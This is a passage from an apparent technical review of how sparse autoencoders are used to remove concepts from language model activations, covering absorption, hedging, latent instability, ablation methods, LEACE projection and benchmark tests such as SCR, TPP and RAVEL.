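This kind of mixing can occur even when concepts are uncorrelated, and adding latents does not fix it. It should be worst for concepts that are present much of the time. For example, a model that represents "this text is in French" would do so at nearly every token of a French document, alongside the document's other concepts. Because such a concept rarely occurs alone, its latent often picks up interference, and the latent's activation may understate how strongly the concept is present. Real autoencoders have bias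 terms and usually a sparsity mechanism, so the theory suggests which concepts are at risk but not how large the errors will be.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that the data determine the concept directions under four conditions. Each input must contain only a few concepts, each concept must have substantial strength when present, the directions must be nearly perpendicular, and any two concepts must rarely occur together. If there are $n$ concepts, the last condition requires that the share of one concept's inputs that also contain a given other concept be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$. Any other decomposition that meets the conditions either agrees with these directions or splits them more finely.

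That result shows only that the data contain the information. Chen and colleagues analyse their own training method, which sets the constant term of each latent so that the latent fires on a chosen share of inputs. A simplified version of this method finds every concept with high probability if the concept directions are random, the concepts are about equally common, and the dictionary is wide enough. The guarantee does not cover TopK autoencoders or those with an L1 penalty.

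The limit on co-occurrence is the hardest condition to satisfy. With a million concepts, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.1 percent. Parent and child concepts such as "animal" and "elephant" violate the limit completely, and "nurse" and "hospital" surely violate it too. In a simulation with 256 concepts, where $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 6 percent, the share of recovered concepts fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. Recovery was also worse when half the concepts were less than 30 percent as common as the rest, although a version of the method with several target firing rates performed better.

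### Concepts that need several dimensions

Both theories give every concept a single direction, but some models place the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate with days and months, for example to find the day four days after Friday.

A latent's activation cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three latents to reach every point on a circle around the origin. Rotating all three together reconstructs the circle equally well, so reconstruction alone does not determine which three the dictionary uses. Each latent will fire on several days of the week, and most days will need more than one latent. Such a dictionary can reconstruct the circle perfectly without having a separate latent for "Wednesday".

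In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They studied how the autoencoders represent such shapes, which they call manifolds, for concepts such as days, colors, temperatures and years. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span the whole shape. Alternatively, each latent could cover a separate patch of it. The autoencoders fell between these extremes, with many overlapping latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Reconstructing a shape required many more latents than the shape has dimensions.

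When the concepts were years, most autoencoders had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who wants a model to forget 1987 would therefore find it in one latent with 1977 and 1997, and in another with the rest of the 1980s.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that changing a single latent often steers a model poorly because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. When they instead moved activations from the average activation for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly. This supports the view that the model uses the curve as a whole, but it does not directly test their explanation of why single latents steer poorly.

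### Latents that change with the random seed

If many sets of latents can describe the same shape equally well, the choice between them may depend on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different seeds. Only 30 percent of the latents were shared across seeds, far below the 94 percent that Leask and colleagues found for a smaller dictionary. TopK autoencoders varied more across seeds than those with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity.

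In the most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the others contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 percent of latents were "stable", with a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were "unstable", with a match in at most 5 percent. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. With an L1 penalty, under 1 percent of latents were unstable, but the reconstruction was worse.

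Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents to make up for this, but the effect on the model's predictions was still much smaller. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments, capitals or punctuation more often. Instability may therefore be only a small problem when removing a broad concept, though it is more likely to affect surface patterns such as word fragments.

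Individual unstable latents did not recur across runs, but the subspace they spanned in one run closely approximated the subspace they spanned in others, so they were not random noise. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty concepts had directions spread over the whole space, and the other twenty shared a single plane. Latents for the eighty recurred in nearly every run, while latents for the twenty recurred only about a quarter of the time because the autoencoders found the plane but divided it differently in each run.

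Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. The real subspace also has many more dimensions than a plane. Its effective dimension was about 60 percent of the full space's, compared with 80 percent for the stable latents, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having settled on particular latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK autoencoder (a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch) for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed almost as well as its reference, but only 2 percent of its latents closely matched any in the reference.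 With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents converge as data increase, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. Twenty concepts in a plane violate the uniqueness condition, because many sets of latents describe the plane equally well. Removing the whole plane would give the same edit in every run, but it would remove all twenty concepts.

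## What happens when latents are switched off

Most attempts to remove a concept with a sparse autoencoder change the activations of the $K$ latents that score highest for the concept, decode the result, and add back the reconstruction error. If the dictionary has absorption or hedging, this procedure leaves part of the concept in place, damages other concepts, or both.

### Scoring and choosing latents

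The simplest score compares how active a latent is on two sets of text. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, use the contrast

$$C_i = \bar z_i^{\,F} - \bar z_i^{\,R},$$

which is the average activation of latent $i$ on the forget set minus its average on the retain set. They choose the latents with the largest contrast, with $K$ between 50 and 500.

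Methods for selecting latents vary. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, uses a score by Cywiński and Deja that first divides each latent's average activation by the sum of all latents' averages on the same set, so it compares shares of total activity. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, count how often latents fire instead of how strongly. They discard every latent that fires too often on the retain set (for example, more than 1 percent of the time), then take the remaining latents that fire most often on the forget set. This rules out any latent that is active everywhere, however strongly it responds to the target.

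Contrast shows where a latent fires but not what it adds to the activation. Attribution takes both into account. For their erasure tests, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe with weights $P$ to detect the concept, and give each latent the score

$$A_i = (d_i \cdot P)\,(\bar z_i^{\,\text{pos}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{neg}}),$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and the two averages come from inputs with and without the concept. The first factor is the change in the probe's output for each unit of the latent's activation. The product is therefore the latent's contribution to the gap between the probe's average outputs on the two kinds of input. A latent that fires on exactly the right inputs still scores zero if its decoder direction is perpendicular to the probe. The formula is exact when the probe reads the autoencoder's own output, while a probe at a later layer requires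 an approximation.

A probe can also miss latents that affect the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the changes a probe implies with the measured effects of switching off single latents in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama models. In 213 of 548 cases with a non-negligible effect, the probe implied no change, because the latent acted through earlier tokens and never fired at the last one, where the probe reads the activation.

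### Changing the activations

The editor then has to decide what to do with the chosen latents. The main options differ in how much of each decoder direction they subtract from the activation:

| Edit | New activation of latent $i$ | What the edit subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | $z_i d_i$ |
| Scaling by a factor $r$ | $r z_i$ | $(1-r)\, z_i d_i$ |
| Graded suppression | $e^{-\alpha \tilde C_i} z_i$ | $(1-e^{-\alpha \tilde C_i})\, z_i d_i$ |
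| Negative clamping | $-m$ if $z_i > 0$, otherwise unchanged | $(z_i + m)\, d_i$ if $z_i > 0$ |

Zero ablation is a special case of scaling. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot-control models, a factor of 0 switches the latent off, a factor between 0 and 1 dampens it, and a negative factor reverses it.

Hatua and colleagues use graded suppression, which suppresses higher-scoring latents more strongly. They rescale the contrasts so that $\tilde C_i$ runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring chosen latent to 1 for the highest, and set $\alpha$ to 4. The top latent then keeps about 2 percent of its activation, and one halfway down the range keeps 14 percent. The lowest-scoring latent keeps all of its activation, so the rule changes fewer than $K$ latents.

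*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) describes a method that adjusts how strongly it suppresses a latent based on the latent's activation level. The method suppresses the latent strongly at levels it reaches only when the target concept is present, and more gently at levels that also occur with other concepts. This can help when two concepts activate the same latent to different degrees.

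Farrell and colleagues use negative clamping, which subtracts the latent's contribution and then pushes the activation a fixed distance in the opposite direction. They found this necessary in their biology tests, where setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect on the model's answer. The edit applies only where the latent fires, which assumes that an irrelevant latent has an activation of exactly zero. But in the data for *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), at most 19 percent of latents ever reached zero, so the method there clamps a latent only when its activation exceeds a threshold above zero.

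### Adding the error back

Write $h$ for the original activation, $\hat h$ for its reconstruction and $e = h - \hat h$ for the reconstruction error. Decoding the changed activations and adding $e$ gives

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} (z_i - \tilde z_i)\, d_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen latents and $\tilde z_i$ is the new activation. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, a paper on finding latents in image generators, writes the edit in this form, which makes its main advantage plain. If none of the chosen latents changes, $h'$ equals $h$ exactly.

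Without the error term, the editor would replace every activation with an imperfect copy. The network would lose whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, even on inputs unrelated to the target. Hatua and colleagues include no error term in their formulas and measure the damage against the unedited model, so their figures combine the effect of suppressing latents with the effect of imperfect reconstruction.

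The error term also has a cost. Suppose a concept has direction $p$, a vector of length 1. After zero ablation, the activation along that direction is

$$h' \cdot p = \sum_{i \notin S} z_i\,(d_i \cdot p) + e \cdot p + b \cdot p ,$$

where $b$ is the decoder's constant. The constant is the same for every input, so it reveals nothing about the concept. The other two terms are leakage: the part of the concept that sits in latents the editor did not choose, and the part that sits in the reconstruction error. Meanwhile, another concept with direction $q$ loses

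$$\sum_{i \in S} z_i\,(d_i \cdot q),$$

which is collateral damage. Choosing more latents can reduce the leakage through other latents, but it has no effect on the leakage through the error. Even an editor who switched off the entire dictionary would leave $e$ in place.

*SAEBench* adds the reconstruction error back in its tests of concept removal but leaves it out of RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Karvonen and colleagues found that including the error frequently lowered the RAVEL score by about 0.02. A plausible reason is that the error still contains some of the information that Paris is in France. More generally, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressed behaviour could be recovered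 while the chosen latents stayed suppressed, mainly through the reconstruction error.

### Removing "animal" from the two dictionaries

The small dictionaries for "animal" and "elephant" give numerical examples of both problems. The coordinates below are the amounts of "animal" and "elephant" in the activation, in that order. In the absorbing dictionary, the "animal" latent does not activate on elephants, and the "elephant" latent's direction includes both the "animal" and "elephant" directions. The hedged dictionary has a single latent with direction $(0.957,\ 0.290)$. Each edit sets a latent to zero and adds the reconstruction error back.

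| Input | Before the edit | Absorbing dictionary, "animal" off | Absorbing dictionary, "elephant" off | Hedged dictionary, its one latent off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another animal | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.08, −0.28) |
| An elephant | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.19, 0.64) |

With absorption, switching off the "animal" latent has no effect on elephants but removes "animal" from other animals. Switching off the "elephant" latent doesn't affect other animals, but it removes both "animal" and "elephant" from elephants. Removing only "animal" from an elephant input would mean changing it to (0, 1). No combination of switching the two latents off can do this, because it either leaves the input at (1, 1) or removes both concepts.

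The contrast scores do not show what else will be deleted when a latent is switched off. If the goal is to remove "elephant" and the retain set contains other animals, the "elephant" latent has a high contrast and the "animal" latent has a negative one. The editor will correctly choose the "elephant" latent, but switching it off will still delete something else.

Partial absorption is easier to repair than complete absorption, and it suggests one reason why negative clamping can succeed where zero ablation fails. Suppose the "animal" latent fires at 0.5 on elephants, and the "elephant" latent supplies the other half of the "animal" direction. Zeroing the "animal" latent leaves (0.5, 1) along the "animal" and "elephant" directions. Clamping it to −0.5 gives (0, 1), because the negative value cancels the remaining half. On other animals, the same clamp overshoots zero and leaves (−0.5, 0).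 If absorption is complete, the latent never fires on elephants, so the clamp never applies to them.

With hedging, the latent's activation on an elephant is $0.957 + 0.290 = 1.247$. Zeroing it subtracts $1.247 \times (0.957,\ 0.290)$, or about (1.19, 0.36). The "animal" component falls below zero, and the "elephant" component shrinks by 36 percent. Other animals get a negative "elephant" component, although they started with none.

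The hedged dictionary has no other latents, so everything left after the edit is reconstruction error. Adding this error back preserves 64 percent of "elephant". It would preserve just as much if the goal were to remove "elephant", because the dictionary has no separate latent for that concept to switch off.

How much the 36 percent matters depends on what later layers do with the activation. The gap in "elephant" between elephants and other animals falls only from 1 to 0.92, because the edit lowers both readings. A new classifier trained on the edited activations could still tell elephants from other animals. But the model's existing layers were trained on the original values. For example, a layer that responds only when "elephant" exceeds 0.7 would stop responding.

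### The trade-off as $K$ grows

Having more latents to choose from in a larger dictionary does not necessarily lead to a better choice. Suppose that elephants, horses and cats each make up 20 percent of the inputs with animals, and that each has an absorbing latent like the one above. The "animal" latent activates on the remaining 40 percent. Its average activation on inputs with animals is 0.4, compared with 0.28 for each of the other three, and none of the four activates on inputs without animals. Ranking by contrast therefore puts "animal" first. Attribution to a probe along $p$ gives the same order, with scores of 0.4 for "animal" and 0.2 for each of the others.

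| $K$ | Latents switched off | Animal inputs that still contain "animal" | Animal inputs that lose their specific kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Animal" | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | And "elephant" | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | And "horse" | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | And "cat" | 0% | 60% |

After the first latent is switched off, every further reduction in leakage brings an equal increase in collateral damage. From $K = 5$ onwards, no leakage is left to remove, so switching off more latents can only add collateral damage.

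Suppressing a latent only partially doesn't improve this trade-off. Halving the "elephant" latent turns (1, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), which weakens both concepts equally. Varying the suppression with the latent's activation level doesn't help either, because the two concepts occur together and produce a single activation. These methods allow partial removal, which may be preferable to either extreme, but they cannot separate two concepts that share one decoder direction.

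Real dictionaries may divide a concept among many rare latents, which makes the last part of the concept especially hard to find. If 300 kinds of animal shared the 60 percent equally, each latent would fire on only 0.2 percent of the animal inputs and have a contrast of about 0.003. A latent for "farm" that fired at strength 1 on 5 percent of the animal inputs and 1 percent of the others would have a contrast of 0.04 and outrank all 300. Attribution would avoid this mistake if the "farm" direction were perpendicular to the probe. But it would still give each rare latent a score of only 0.002, so any frequently active latent that overlapped slightly with the probe could rank above them.

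There is no agreed way to choose $K$. In their first set of erasure tests, Karvonen and colleagues raised $K$ until different autoencoders gave measurably different results. They needed more latents for larger models and call the best number an open problem. For *SAEBench*, they tried values from 5 to 500 and based their main results on 20, which is few enough to inspect by hand. The relative performance of different types of autoencoder was similar from 5 to 50 but not at 500. In the biology tests of Farrell and colleagues, switching off 20 or 50 latents instead of 10 did more damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

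Baker automates the choice by searching for the smallest set of latents, up to 64, from which a classifier can detect the concept with at least 95 percent of the accuracy it achieves with all latents. But detecting a concept can require fewer latents than removing it. If two latents always fire together and both carry the concept, a classifier needs only one of them, while removing the concept requires switching off both.

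Baker partly makes up for this when setting the edit's strength. A second classifier reads the raw activations, so it can detect the concept outside the chosen latents. The method searches a permitted range of strengths, including negative scaling, for the weakest edit that leaves this classifier recognising the concept in at most 5 percent of the image patches where it did before. If no setting achieves this, the method uses the strongest one. Baker notes that the check covers only one layer, and that later layers or the text prompt can still restore the concept.

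### Removing a direction without a dictionary

An editor who has labelled examples of a concept can also remove it without a sparse autoencoder. The simplest method is projection, which deletes everything the activation contains along a direction $u$ of length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u .$$

If $u$ is the true "animal" direction $p$, an elephant goes from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and any other animal from (1, 0) to (0, 0). Neither dictionary could produce this result. The two concepts are perfectly separable in the activations, so the failure comes from the learned latents.

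The hedged latent's direction is about 17 degrees away from the concept's direction. Its encoder and decoder are the same vector, so switching the latent off amounts to projecting out the wrong direction.

Projection works this well only if the editor knows $p$. A natural estimate is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. But a quarter of the animals in the hedging example are elephants, so this estimate is (1, 0.25). Projecting along that direction leaves an elephant at (−0.18, 0.71), a loss of 29 percent of "elephant", which is almost as bad as the hedged latent. Both errors occur because the two concepts appear together. The editor could recover $p$ by leaving elephants out of the comparison, but would first have to know that elephants were skewing the estimate.

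*LEACE* takes such correlations into account. It subtracts the average activation, rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation with one another, projects out the concept there, and reverses the rescaling. In symbols,

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma} W\,(h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $W$ the rescaling and $W^{+}$ its inverse (or nearest equivalent). $\Sigma$ is the covariance between the activation and the concept, and $P_{W\Sigma}$ is the projection onto its rescaled direction. Plain projection is the special case in which the data already have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves. In the hedging example, where 5 percent of inputs contain an elephant, 15 percent another animal and 80 percent no animal, the results are:

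| Input | Before | Projection along $p$ | Projection along the difference in averages | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An elephant | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.18, 0.71) | (0.2, 0.80) |
| Another animal | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.06, −0.24) | (0.2, −0.20) |
| No animal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.05) |

LEACE makes the first coordinate the same for every input and preserves the full gap of 1 between elephants and other animals. It also shifts the second coordinate, because "elephant" implies "animal". After projection along $p$, the average amount of "elephant" is 0.25 on inputs with animals and 0 on the rest, so a linear classifier could still predict which inputs contain animals better than a constant guess would. LEACE brings both averages to 0.05. Hiding a concept from linear classifiers is therefore a different goal from deleting its direction, even in this simple case.

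A nonlinear classifier could still detect "animal", since any input whose second coordinate is not 0.05 contains an animal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score can remain useful for ranking. If the inputs are ordered from the lowest second coordinate to the highest, there is a 75 percent chance that a random input with an animal comes before a random input without one. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) acknowledges that traces of a concept may remain even when researchers train a network to keep it in its own dimension and then delete that dimension.

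LEACE can be quite precise. After it removed gender from the embeddings of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. In another experiment, LEACE removed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. This raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas a method that projects without correcting for correlations raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. Some increase is inevitable if the model relies on parts of speech, but the difference between the two methods suggests that the cruder one also removed a lot of unrelated information.

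LEACE minimises the average change to the activation without accounting for how that change affects other concepts. To protect a particular concept, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the condition that the edit must preserve the activation's covariance with that concept. The paper proves that this condition makes no difference to a new linear classifier trained on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). It can matter for a language model, because the model's later layers are not retrained after the edit. However, the editor has to choose the concept to protect in advance, and the method offers no similar guarantee for other concepts.

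So far, the two concept directions have been perpendicular. Suppose instead that they are unit vectors $u$ and $v$ with cosine similarity $c$. Projecting out $u$ turns $v$ into $v - cu$, whose squared length is $1 - c^2$. The second concept therefore loses a share $c^2$ of its squared length:

- 1 percent at a similarity of 0.1
- 25 percent at 0.5
- 81 percent at 0.9

A better dictionary cannot avoid this damage. The closest vector to $v$ with no component along $u$ is $v - cu$, so any edit that completely removes that component must change $v$ at least as much as subtracting $cu$ does. An ideal latent for the first concept would be inactive when only the second is present, so switching it off would leave $v$ intact, but the activation would still contain an amount $c$ along $u$. For two random directions in $n$ dimensions, $c^2$ averages only $1/n$, which is negligible in a large model.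 The damage becomes serious for related concepts, whose directions may be much closer.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a similar limit for image generators, using a measure of how much the activations for one concept overlap with those for others. For a given strength of removal, the overlap sets the minimum collateral damage, and the method determines how close the result comes to that minimum. Across five concepts, the estimated overlap ranged from 0.27 for "castle" to 0.89 for "dog", and removing a concept with more overlap did more damage to neighbouring concepts. The overlap also depends on the model. For "castle", it was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 0.72 in the larger SDXL.

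## How separation is measured, and whether the measures can be trusted

The examples with animals and elephants specified the true directions, which made it possible to calculate the leakage and the collateral damage. Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers edit the latents for one concept and measure how this changes the accuracy of classifiers or the model's own answers. Most of these tests developed from a single experiment on gender and professions.

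### SHIFT and its easy dataset

In that experiment, a person judged which of a profession classifier's latents were irrelevant to the task, and Marks and colleagues switched those latents off. They introduced the method as SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). An optional last step is to train the edited classifier further on the same data.

The texts came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

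| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Matches profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents off, chosen by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents off, chosen with the test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons set to their averages, chosen with the test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
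| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50 percent of the time, so the edit removed nearly all of the reliance on gender. Choosing the latents by hand also worked at least as well as a procedure that used the right answers. Nobody could choose neurons by hand in the same way, because almost none of them were interpretable.

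But the task may be too easy. Biographies reveal gender through words such as "he" and "her", so a dictionary could succeed with latents that recognise a few tokens, whether or not it had separated gender from anything else. Karvonen and colleagues found evidence for this in 2024 by repeating the experiment with latents from different parts of the model. Switching off latents at every location gave 88 percent accuracy on profession, and switching off only those at the embedding, where a token's vector contains nothing yet from the surrounding text, gave 86 percent. Switching off only those in the later layers gave 84 percent, so the embedding latents weren't essential, but the later ones may also respond mainly to gendered words. Deleting these words from the biographies before training would be simpler and need no autoencoder. SHIFT may well work for concepts that a short list of words doesn't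 reveal, but results on this dataset can't establish that.

### Spurious Correlation Removal

SHIFT also needs a person to read descriptions of latents, which is impractical for comparing hundreds of dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues automated it as Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They train one linear probe on biased data, such as male professors and female nurses, and a second probe to detect only the unwanted concept. They set to zero the $n$ latents with the largest attribution scores for the second probe, positive or negative, and test the first probe on balanced data. The score is

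$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{edited}}$ are the biased probe's accuracy before and after the edit, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a probe that had balanced training data. The figures from the SHIFT experiment give $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$. The 55 neurons would score 0.44. An edit that destroyed all information about profession as well would leave the probe guessing, at 50 percent, and score −0.38.

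SCR therefore penalises collateral damage, but only to one neighbouring concept. The score also depends on how much the biased probe relies on each cue. For a male nurse or a female professor, the two cues imply different answers, so any answer the probe gives is right about one label and wrong about the other. These groups make up half of the balanced data, so the probe's accuracies on gender and profession cannot average more than 75 percent, and a probe that already relies almost entirely on the wanted cue has no room to improve.

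The probe relies more on gender in some models and more on profession in others. With professors and nurses in Pythia-70M, its predictions matched gender 77 percent of the time and profession 72 percent, and the best edit raised the figure for profession to 91 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, they matched profession 86 percent of the time and gender only 64 percent. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task for that model, removing profession to improve the classification of gender, which rose to 83 percent. They also found that training the probe in large batches could almost eliminate its use of gender. The score therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to the autoencoder.

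### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR works only with data that carry two labels. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) works with any set of classes, such as accountants, dentists and filmmakers. It uses one probe per class. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after an edit that zeroes the latents for class $i$, the score is

$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

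The first term is the damage to the intended probe and the second is the damage to the others. (The formula in *SAEBench* has the opposite signs, which would give a good autoencoder a negative score, but the published scores follow the version here.)

Suppose all three probes start at 95 percent. Switching off the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe to 75 percent, the accountant probe to 90 and the filmmaker probe to 94. The intended loss is 20 points and the average unintended loss is 3, so "dentist" contributes 0.17 to the score. It would have contributed nothing if all three probes had lost 20 points, or if none had changed, so we cannot tell from a TPP score near zero whether completeness or isolation is the problem.

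SCR and TPP don't run the rest of the language model after an edit. They therefore take only a few minutes per autoencoder, but they can't show how the edit changes the text the model writes. They also don't retrain their probes after the edit. If a probe fails, the concept is no longer detectable along that probe's direction, but a new classifier might still detect it elsewhere in the activations. LEACE gives a much stronger guarantee, that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

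### RAVEL: cause and isolation

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does run the model, to test whether one fact about an entity can be changed without changing others. In one example, the experimenters give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the values of the supposed "continent" features with their values from a prompt about Tokyo. If the features carry the continent, the model should now output "Asia". The experimenters then make the same replacement with the prompt "People in Paris speak". If the features carry only the continent, the model should still output "French".

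The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the second entity's. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall "disentangle" score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation}).$$

Suppose the edit changes the continent correctly in 80 percent of cases, preserves the language in 90 percent, and preserves the country in 60 percent. The cause score is 0.80, the isolation score is 0.75, and the overall score is 0.775.

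An edit can score about 0.5 on this scale without separating any concepts. An edit with no effect would have a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 1, for an overall score of 0.5. Replacing everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo would also score about 0.5. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a supervised method that can learn new directions, so the useful range for autoencoders, from about 0.5 to 0.87, is fairly narrow. They also help the autoencoders by training a mask on 7,000 labelled examples to choose which latents to swap.

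An autoencoder can score low because the model itself does not separate two attributes. A city's country determines its continent, for example, so a model may not store the two separately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no feature with perfect scores for both cause and isolation. They included attributes with different degrees of association. Latitude and longitude, for instance, are much less closely linked than country and continent.

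### Why zeroing is stricter than steering

RAVEL's swaps steer the model towards a new answer, and steering can succeed where zeroing fails. Suppose ten latents each contribute 1 to a concept, and the model expresses the concept when the total exceeds 4. An editor has found three of the ten. Zeroing them leaves a total of 7, so the model still expresses the concept. Clamping the same three to −2 brings the total down to 1, and the model stops expressing it, even though the editor hasn't found the other seven. Similarly, in RAVEL a few strong "Asia" latents may outweigh the "Europe" latents that the mask missed.

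A successful steering test is therefore weak evidence of completeness, which is why Karvonen and colleagues based SCR and TPP on zeroing features. Their reasoning is sound, but the scores may still be inaccurate.

### Repeating the tests and training for longer

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six *SAEBench* tests: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, two versions of sparse probing, and automated interpretation. Sparse probing trains a classifier on the few latents that best indicate a concept. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires.

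The simplest check was to run each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The autoencoder was a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. In the table, variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. The last column gives the smallest difference between two autoencoders that a single run of each could reliably detect.

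| Score | Average | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

With 50 latents, two TPP scores must differ by almost as much as the score itself for the difference to be meaningful. With 20 latents, the number Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results, TPP varied by 36 percent. RAVEL's overall score is far steadier than its two parts, which suggests that their errors cancel. Each run seems to strike a slightly different balance between changing the target and protecting the rest. The pattern was similar for three other dictionaries, from Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, although Chanin could run RAVEL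 only on Gemma.

Averaging five runs per autoencoder would reduce this noise enough to cut the thresholds by more than half. A score that moves in the wrong direction is a worse problem. Chanin trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK autoencoders and two were Matryoshka autoencoders, whose training requires each of several nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activation by itself. Reconstruction, sparse probing and RAVEL's overall score improved with training. But TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four autoencoders, and so did SCR. With ten latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

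In a similar check in 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that both scores rose on average. Their earlier check covered 200 million tokens, starting from an untrained autoencoder, while Chanin measured the trend only after the first 100 million. The two results may be compatible, since the scores could rise quickly at first and then slowly decline.

The falling scores might be partly correct. The training loss rewards absorption, so longer training could make concepts harder to remove even as it improves reconstruction. Chanin takes the decline as proof that the scores are faulty, because it would otherwise mean that training makes an autoencoder worse. But we can't tell from the trend alone whether the test is bad or separation really declined. We would need data with known answers.

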